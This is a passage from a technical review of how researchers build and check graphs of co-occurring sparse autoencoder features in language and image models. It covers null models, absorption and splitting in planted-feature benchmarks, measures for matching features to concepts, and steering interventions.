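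A pilot run published in the same year shows how such controls work. It shares the paper's main steps, its Gemma Scope SAEs and one of its text collections, FineWeb, so the two are probably one project. One difference is that the pilot screens pairs by correlation, while the paper screens them by the tokens on which they fire. The pilot used the dictionary of 131,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and worked as follows:

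1. Sample activations on random sequences of text.
2. For each feature, test its correlations with the others, control the false discovery rate, and keep the strongest candidates.
3. Run a nodewise lasso on those candidates, and keep a link only if the regressions for both features select it.
4. Repeat this on 30 samples. For each sample, also build a control graph after shuffling every feature's activations separately.

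The more often a link recurred, the less likely it was to be a product of chance:

| Samples in which a link appears | Links in the real data | Links expected from shuffled data | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| at least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | less than 0.01% |
| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
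| at least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

A graph drawn from a single sample would be nearly worthless, but requiring each link to appear in a second sample removes most of the chance links. This leaves 57,047 links out of 8.6 billion possible pairs, an average of fewer than one per feature.

The 96% in the first row is too high. By subtraction, 147,562 links appeared exactly once in the real data, compared with 194,292 in the shuffled data, presumably because real associations take up candidate places that accidental ones would otherwise fill. Even if every link that appeared only once were false, the false share in the first row would be about 73%.

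Of the shuffled links, 1,981 appeared twice, whereas only about two would have done so if the links had fallen evenly over all pairs of features. That many repeats would be expected if only about 4,400 features took part. Chance links therefore concentrate on a small part of the dictionary, most likely on features whose firing rates make them easy to select by accident. A second appearance means much less for a pair of these features than for most other pairs, and a single threshold for the whole graph does not account for this difference.

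Requiring a link to appear in all 30 samples is too strict for measuring how many links are real. A link that the method finds in 90% of samples has only a 4% chance of appearing in every one. Near-duplicate features make this worse, because the lasso may select a different one each time. The 302 links that passed joined 227 features, 98 of them in one connected group. Several groups of five to nine features had clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and negation, and most of the very small groups were near-duplicates. The grammatical themes would also be expected if the strictest threshold mainly selected for frequency, since grammatical features fire often in every sample.

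### What the shuffling destroys

Shuffling across tokens removes the association between features, but it also removes the bursts, each feature's preference for certain documents, and the variation in how many features are active per token. The estimated false share of 3.5% therefore includes only links that would arise by chance if tokens were independent.

Resampling partly compensates for this. If each sample contains different documents, an accidental overlap between two bursts in one document will rarely recur in another sample. But links from a shared topic will recur, as will links between duplicates or between features that prefer tokens with many active features. Shifting each feature's activations within its documents would be a better control for links on particular tokens.

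The lasso should remove some of the indirect links, but it can adjust only for features that passed the screening. It can't adjust for a topic whose feature narrowly missed the cut, or for one that no feature represents. The screening also excludes pairs that are related only after conditioning, because their raw correlation is too low. This is a sensible precaution against links that conditioning creates, but it means that the pilot's graph contains only links from the correlation graph. The two graphs can still look very different, so this is consistent with the paper's finding that raw correlations explain its graphs poorly.

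The paper also reports graphs built from a second collection, WMDP-bio, which deals with hazardous biology. Some of the structure appeared in both collections, and some in only one. Links that appear in both are less likely to result from the mix of topics in either, but they could still come from how the SAE divides concepts, since both graphs used Gemma Scope dictionaries.

### Clusters that depend on the size of the dictionary

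Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* describes groups of features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that fire together and jointly represent a range of related meanings. One group represents position within a web address. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, from the same project, gives days of the week as another example and reports that features fire together more than chance predicts, even in large SAEs.

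These clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. The language model was the same throughout, so at least part of the clustering must come from the SAE. Clarke concludes that the clustering mainly affects small SAEs with coarse features.

The measure may account for some of the decline. According to Winnicki, the project used Jaccard to build its graphs. Suppose features A and P fire on the same 1,000 tokens, so their Jaccard is 1. If a larger SAE splits A into ten features that each fire on 100 of those tokens, each still fires only with P, but its Jaccard with P is 0.1. A fixed cut-off above 0.1 would then remove all ten links to P. The conditional probability that P fires when any one of the ten fires would still be 1.

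In a comment on the forum post *Broken Latents*, Clarke describes a weekday group in which a general feature fired alongside the feature for a specific day. The general feature's activity depended on whether the token began with a space. When both features fired, each had roughly half its usual strength, which lowers the correlation between their strengths even if they often fire together. For example, if two features each fire 1,000 times, share 500 tokens, and have half their normal strength on those, phi is 0.50 but Pearson's $r$ is 0.20. Raising the activation threshold would remove the shared firings first.

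It is less clear how much these clusters matter for interpretation. Clarke's summary states that the features can largely be interpreted individually, while *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* states that this is true for only some of the groups. For the other groups, a link is a useful sign that the features should be interpreted together.

Graphs that link features across layers have a related problem. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* links GPT-2 features that are active on one prompt by their Jaccard similarity over many other prompts. The model adds each layer's output to a running total, so much of the information in one layer is still present in the next. A strong link may therefore mean only that the same feature has persisted. The graphs can still help check labels. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found features that GPT-3.5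 had labelled wrongly by looking for descriptions that did not fit those of neighbouring features. In its ablation checks, the correlational links often, but not always, corresponded to causal ones.

### Parents and children

A hierarchy needs a measure with a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* makes feature P a parent of feature C if P is active on most of the inputs where C is. It studied image models, with 6,144 features in most of its SAEs and 500,000 images for building the graph in its main experiments. Its measure, conditional co-activation, weights each image by the strength of the child:

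$$\frac{\text{total strength of C on images where P is also active}}{\text{total strength of C on all images}}.$$

The study drew a link if this ratio exceeded 0.9 and excluded features active on fewer than 20 images. Without the weights, these rules would rarely link unrelated features by chance. If a child is active on 20 images and an unrelated feature is active on half of all images, they would share at least 18 images about twice in 10,000 cases. But with the weights, outliers can again create links. A child with strength 200 on one image and 1 on 19 others passes the threshold for any feature active on that one image.

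The study also removed features with very many children. These features were often active on nearly every image and had no clear meaning. If a parent, child and grandchild formed a chain, the study deleted the link from parent to grandchild. This removes one kind of indirect link, but only when the intermediate feature is in the dictionary.

Masked cosine similarity compares activation strengths on the inputs where a feature is active. Using it instead of conditional co-activation changed the graphs but not the main differences between SAE designs. In the new graphs, parents were active alongside their children less reliably. This is weak evidence for conditional co-activation, because that measure selects links by how reliably parents are active alongside their children.

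Better evidence comes from the SAE design whose conditional rates on the image model CLIP were too low to build a tree. This design reconstructs each input step by step, which discourages similar features from firing together. Masked cosine similarity did produce a graph of about 500 features for it. However, the supposed child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of the links, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so an empty graph was the better result for this SAE.

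Some links that met the 0.9 threshold still made little sense. One parent grouped images of the moon, plants and birds, apparently because of accidental co-occurrence. Another covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captioned images, and the word "pool" connects all three. This second link is spurious if the graph is meant to describe what the images show, but not if it is meant to describe how CLIP represents them.

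### A graph of one textbook

Restricting the text to one domain removes the broadest indirect links. Winnicki built a graph from a biology textbook, using SAEs with 65,000 features for two layers of a Gemma model. A filter kept features that were common in the book, more active there than in textbooks on history and geology, or concentrated in particular chapters. Winnicki then used a language model to check whether each remaining feature concerned biology. This removed many punctuation and formatting features, which would otherwise have had links throughout the graph.

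Winnicki counted a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeded the feature's own threshold. A feature counted as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. Winnicki calculated the Jaccard index at all four levels and kept each feature's strongest neighbours.

The individual thresholds handle differences in scale between features well. The rule for keeping neighbours is riskier, because it guarantees links even to a feature that is related to nothing. A feature's best match can become an edge even if their Jaccard similarity is only 0.02. No null model was used to identify such cases.

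Features from the same chapter of the book lay close together in the graph, and the four subchapters on the respiratory system occupied overlapping but distinct parts of the same region. Winnicki acknowledges that the filter used chapter labels, although the graph-building step did not. A filter that favours features concentrated in a few chapters makes the chapters easier to separate in the graph. A fairer test would select the features without chapter information or use a different book.

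The graphs built from sentences and paragraphs matched the chapters best, probably because a book has thousands of sentences but few chapters. In a book with 20 chapters, two unrelated features that each occur in one chapter have a 5% chance of occurring in the same chapter, which would give them a Jaccard index of 1.

Winnicki also had a language model describe each link after reading sentences with both features and sentences with only one. For example, a feature labelled "yellow" was linked to one for national parks, and most of the sentences they shared were about Yellowstone. The two features did occur together, but the labels alone would have suggested a connection between parks and a colour.

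### Unexpected patterns in datasets

Jiang and colleagues looked for links between features with unrelated descriptions, so the same kind of mislabelled pair could mislead them. They used an SAE with 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B and selected pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a description similarity below 0.2. The similarity limit removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", along with many duplicates and parent–child pairs. It also favours pairs like "yellow" and "national parks", where a poor description makes a trivial link look surprising.

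One test of the method used 990 texts from the Pile and ten generated texts with planted patterns: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative views on economics in an academic tone. The method recovered these patterns. A language model that read the texts directly did not find the patterns reliably, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

The test shows that the method can find patterns that occur in very few documents, where NPMI gives its highest scores, but it doesn't measure how many accidental pairs also pass the cut-off. In a set of 5,000 comments, two features that each occur in five comments and occur together in one have an NPMI of 0.62. If 1,000 unrelated features were this rare, about 2,500 pairs would share a comment by chance and pass.

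Jiang and colleagues checked the pairs from real data by having a language model judge separately whether each concept was present in a text, then recalculating NPMI from these judgements. The scores were generally higher than for pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model, which is good evidence that the features fire on the concepts in their descriptions. But the check used part of the same dataset, so an accidental overlap in those documents would still count as a success. Testing on new documents, or requiring each pair to share a minimum number of documents, would protect against this.

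Jiang and colleagues got their most convincing result by following up a link with new data. In 10,000 examples from the training set of Tulu 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompt occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the response, which contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts that varied in five respects and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama never used it. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered the sentence even in some programming tasks.

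The link between mathematics and hope arose indirectly, because the people who made the dataset had asked for that sentence as part of the format. Anyone studying how the model represents the two concepts would call the link spurious, but it led directly to a habit the model had picked up, which matters to someone checking the training data.

### The designs compared

The last column lists which of the four causes (chance, artefacts, indirect links and the dictionary) each design leaves at least partly open.

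| Study | Measure | Window | Threshold | Null model or other check | Causes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | phi and four others | 256 tokens | none, since they formed groups instead of edges | shuffled group labels, random directions | indirect links, dictionary |
| Pilot run on Gemma 2 27B | nodewise lasso | one token | selected in both regressions, in at least 2 of 30 samples | each feature shuffled across tokens | indirect links through unmeasured topics, dictionary |
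| Deng and colleagues | Pearson correlation | one token, within one prompt | above 0.9 | no null model for edges, but ablation of whole groups | all four |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* | conditional co-activation | one image | 0.9, and at least 20 active images | random baselines for the finished graph | artefacts from outliers, indirect links, dictionary |
| Winnicki | Jaccard | sentence to chapter | strongest neighbours of each feature | comparison with the book's chapters | all four |
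| Jiang and colleagues | NPMI | whole document | above 0.6, with dissimilar descriptions | planted patterns, judgements by a language model | chance for rare features, artefacts of document length, indirect links, mislabelled features |

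## Planted features and interventions in neural networks

Most of these graphs don't show whether a link comes from the language model or from the dictionary that the SAE learned. Researchers can test this with planted features, much as ecologists use simulated communities. A researcher chooses some directions, decides how often they fire together, adds them up into artificial activation vectors, and trains an SAE on those vectors. If two learned features are associated differently from the planted features they represent, the difference must come from the SAE or from sampling error.

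### How a dictionary changes an association

Suppose a planted feature for animals fires on 10,000 of a million tokens, and one for dogs fires on 2,000 of those 10,000 and nowhere else. Their phi is 0.45, the highest possible at these firing rates.

If the directions $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the activation vector on a dog token is $a + d$. An SAE can reconstruct this vector with two separate features, at a total strength of 2, or with a single feature along $a + d$, at a strength of 1.41. Since training rewards sparse solutions, the SAE tends to learn the combined direction for dogs, and its animal feature tends to stay inactive on dog tokens. This is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a specific one fires.

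The learned animal feature now fires on 8,000 tokens, none of them shared with the dog feature. Phi is −0.004, and independent features would share 16 tokens on average, so the two features appear mutually exclusive in a significance test. The original relation is still partly visible in the learned dog direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the animal direction. Features that have similar directions but never fire together are therefore a warning sign, although neighbouring features on a scale such as temperature can show the same pattern.

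Splitting mostly hides associations. Suppose two planted features each fire on 10,000 tokens and share 8,000, for a phi of 0.80. If the SAE splits the first into four features that each fire on a different quarter of its tokens, each has a phi of only 0.40 with the second. Because the four parts never fire together, they also add six negatively associated pairs. If the SAE splits the second feature into four as well, independently of the first split, phi between a part of one and a part of the other falls to 0.20.

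Merging features can create an association between them. Suppose planted features A and C each fire on 1,000 tokens and never together, while a third, M, fires on half of A's tokens and half of C's. An SAE with room for only two features may mix some of M into both, as in the feature hedging example, where the learned directions were $a + 0.5m$ and $c + 0.5m$. If it also reads activations along these directions, scaled to length 1, its version of A fires at 0.89 when A is alone, 1.34 when M joins it, and 0.45 when M fires without A. Each learned feature then fires on 1,500 tokens, and they share 1,000. Their phi is 0.67, although A and C never fire together.

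A threshold between 0.45 and 0.89 would remove this false link. In SAEs trained on language models, weak and strong activations are harder to separate, so raising the threshold is a useful check but does not reliably remove false links.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, an ICML 2026 paper, derives conditions that the best possible dictionary must satisfy when training penalises total activation. It uses these conditions, rather than planted features, to explain splitting and absorption. It also finds that splitting can stop as dictionaries grow.

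### What SAEs recover

Four planted features are enough to produce absorption in practice. Spare capacity can also create a spurious link. When an SAE with eight features is trained on four independent planted features that each fire 20% of the time, it may learn an extra feature for the cases where two particular planted features fire together. The SAE's separate features for those two then stay off in these cases, so the phi between them is −0.19 instead of zero.

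An SAE that uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder avoids both errors in these small tests, but it can still merge planted features when it has too few features of its own. When there are 20 planted features, an SAE with five features recovers five of them exactly if all 20 fire independently. If a sixth planted feature fires whenever at least one of two recovered features fires, the SAE mixes part of the sixth into both of those features.

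*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) planted a tree of concepts and varied how similar the directions within each level were. Standard SAEs did not reproduce the tree's structure faithfully. A matching-pursuit SAE, which selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next, preserved the structure within and across levels.

*SynthSAEBench* tested the same design on a much larger scale, with less favourable results. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. For every sample, it draws correlated Gaussian values, one per feature, and a feature fires if its value exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent fires at a time. The SAEs had 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than were planted, and were trained on 200 million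 samples.

The matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the planted directions overlapped more, reconstruction improved further and recovery got worse. Their flexible feature selection apparently lets them fit the accidental overlap between directions, which would matter less in a small tree.

Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their features, did best, with an average F1 that peaked at about 0.88. F1 here is the Dice index between a learned feature's firings and those of the planted feature with the most similar direction. Logistic-regression probes, which learn from the true labels, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained most of the information that the SAEs missed.

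For a graph, the kind of error matters more than the F1 score. If two learned features each had an F1 of 0.88 and each one's errors were unrelated to the other feature, phi between them would shrink by about 23%, which is tolerable. But the absorbed animal feature has an F1 of 0.89, and its association with dogs has the wrong sign. The benchmark's metrics score features one at a time and don't compare learned associations with planted ones, so they can't show which kind of error is more common. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these planted features to check the tests that researchers apply to SAEs for language models, and its scores have the same limitation.

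*SynthSAEBench* also varied the strength of the planted correlations. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction for most designs and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs merge correlated features. However, all the correlations tested were weak. The benchmark builds them from 25 random factors of scale $s$, so a typical correlation between two of the underlying Gaussian values is $s^2\sqrt{25}$, or 0.05 at the standard setting of $s = 0.1$. At that correlation, two features that each fire on 0.1% of samples would fire together about 1.7 times as often as they would by chance, which gives a phi of 0.0007.

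The test went up to $s = 0.25$, but the higher values probably added little. The published recipe shrinks all the factors if they account for nearly all the variance of any one feature, which should happen at about $s = 0.13$ with 16,384 features. Above that, the typical correlation stays near 0.08. The small effect on F1 is therefore weak evidence about strongly correlated features, which in this benchmark come from the hierarchy.

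Probes allow the same check on a real language model, at least for concepts that someone can label. If a probe for animals responds to dog tokens but the SAE's animal feature doesn't, the exclusion between the animal and dog features comes from the SAE's dictionary rather than the language model.

### A theoretical limit on co-occurrence

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a simplified version of their training method recovers the direction of every planted feature under certain conditions. Each sample must contain only a few features, the features must be about equally common, and their directions must be nearly perpendicular. The remaining condition limits co-occurrence:

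$$\max_{i\neq j} P(j\text{ fires}\mid i\text{ fires}) \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of true features. For 16,384 features, the right-hand side is 0.8%, and for 131,000 it is 0.28%.

This requirement is very strict. If two features are independent, the probability that the second fires given the first is the second's firing rate. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens would break the limit even with features independent of it. If a child fires only with its parent, the probability that the parent fires given the child is 1, about 360 times the limit for the larger dictionary. The guarantee thus applies to data with almost none of the strong positive links an analyst would want to draw.

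The planted features in *SynthSAEBench* exceed the limit by a wide margin, but the best SAEs still recovered many of them fairly well. However, in a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active per sample, recovery collapsed as the largest conditional probability approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 6.25%. This agrees with the theory, although testing a single value of $n$ can't confirm that the threshold falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

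Even where the limit holds, the theory is about directions. Under its definition, a feature still counts as identifiable if a dictionary splits it into several parts that combine to give the original direction. Such a split could weaken every link the feature has.

### Matching features to concepts

Before calling a learned feature "the animal feature", a researcher has to compare its activations with labels that mark where animals occur. The measures for this are largely the same as those used for pairs of features. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 of these measures on neurons from vision and language models, using two sanity checks. The first removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second makes the concept too broad by adding wrong positive labels at random until the number of positive labels doubles.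 A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues required only a drop of more than 0.001 in over 90% of neurons. Just five measures clearly passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, Jaccard, F1, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

The failures are easiest to see with an ideal on/off feature that fires on exactly the labelled inputs, 0.1% of the total. Every measure below starts at 1 and should fall:

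| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (simple matching) | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Share of active inputs with the label | 0.50 | 1 |
| Share of labelled inputs that are active | 1 | 0.50 |
| Overlap coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 (Dice) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
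| Pearson (phi) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because 99.9% of the inputs are silent and unlabelled. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active inputs that have the label and the share of silent inputs that don't. In a million inputs, wrongly labelling 1,000 silent ones lowers the second share by only 0.1 percentage points. The difference in mean activation misses the opposite error, because 500 active inputs without a label barely change the unlabelled mean when averaged with 999,000 silent ones.

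For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except the share of active inputs with the label passed the simulated version of the second check. That share is still popular. For example, researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether those inputs fit the description. This doesn't show how many other inputs also fit it.

Some evaluations use a common sampling shortcut that has a similar effect: they take half of their inputs from the strongest activations and half at random. With 25 inputs of each kind and a concept that occurs in 0.2% of inputs, the random half would include one of the wrong extra labels only about 5% of the time. On real neurons, Pearson correlation detected the doubled labels in 60% of cases with this sampling, compared with 99.9% without it.

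Spearman correlation failed both checks because its score depends mostly on inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. It should do better on an SAE, where all inputs on which a feature is inactive tie at exactly zero and the coefficient is close to phi.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and tested whether the correct description scored higher than incorrect ones under each measure. Pearson correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity. Measures that reduce activations to on or off did somewhat worse, probably because they ignore how strong the activations are.

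These results are a good guide for deciding whether a feature and a concept are the same thing, and for finding duplicates. They are less useful for other associations. The overlap coefficient, which was not among the 18 measures, fails both checks because it ignores whether one set is larger than the other, but the same property makes it suitable for linking a child to its parent. Pearson correlation passes the checks, but that does not make it safe for a feature graph. Its main weakness is its sensitivity to a huge activation on a single shared token, which the checks do not test because moving labels at random never creates one.

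### Silencing and amplifying groups

Unlike planted features, which are artificial, interventions test a real model. Deng and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and 16,384-feature SAEs for its layers. They asked the model questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China and "capital city". The three tasks covered facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs, such as the past tense. The model answered all the unaltered questions correctly.

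To change an answer, they silenced the group of co-active features for the concept or relation in the question, and amplified the group for another. They counted a success if the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified group:

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

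The country results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. The effects were also fairly specific. With the country groups silenced, accuracy was still 93% on translation and stayed at 100% on verbs. The verb groups were less specific, and silencing them reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

Some of this success comes from selection, because Deng and colleagues chose the groups by hand, partly based on the effects of silencing them, and tuned the amplification strength using the same success rates they report. The tuning probably added little to the 96%, since the settings on either side gave 87% and 84%. But only a narrow range of strengths works. Success was highest when they raised features by 10% of their maximum observed activation, and fell to 22% at 25%.

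The study mainly compared the groups with the single feature whose removal changed the model's predictions most. On country facts, the single feature achieved 83%, 83% and 75%. The groups clearly did better, which suggests that the model spreads each concept over several features. However, intervening on a group also changes more features at once, and the study did not include random groups matched for size, layer, firing rate and strength, so it doesn't show that co-activation predicts the effects better than a matched random grouping would.

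The most informative control would be a group of features active on the word "China", chosen without a correlation threshold. Each prompt named the country only once, so the threshold could not separate features that fire only on its name. Deng and colleagues partly made up for this by keeping only the features that appeared in a country's group for all three relations. A list of features active on the country's name in all three prompts might work equally well.

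The interventions show that the chosen groups influence the model's answers, but a shared influence on the output is not evidence that features depend on each other. The "China" and "capital city" groups both helped produce the answer "Beijing", yet no edge connected them. Testing an edge between two layers would require silencing the earlier feature and measuring the later one.

Successful steering is also weak evidence of how many edges are false. Suppose half the features in a group are there by accident and don't contribute to the answer. Silencing them changes almost nothing, so the group passes the test as easily as one with no false members. Amplifying them might do some harm, but tuning the strength can limit it.

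The threshold for an edge was not based on an error rate either. Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate a layer's computation. They tried progressively lower thresholds and found that 0.7 was better than 0.9 for identifying groups that affected the output. Steering then succeeded in about 27% of cases. These results don't show how many of the links at 0.7 would also have appeared by chance.
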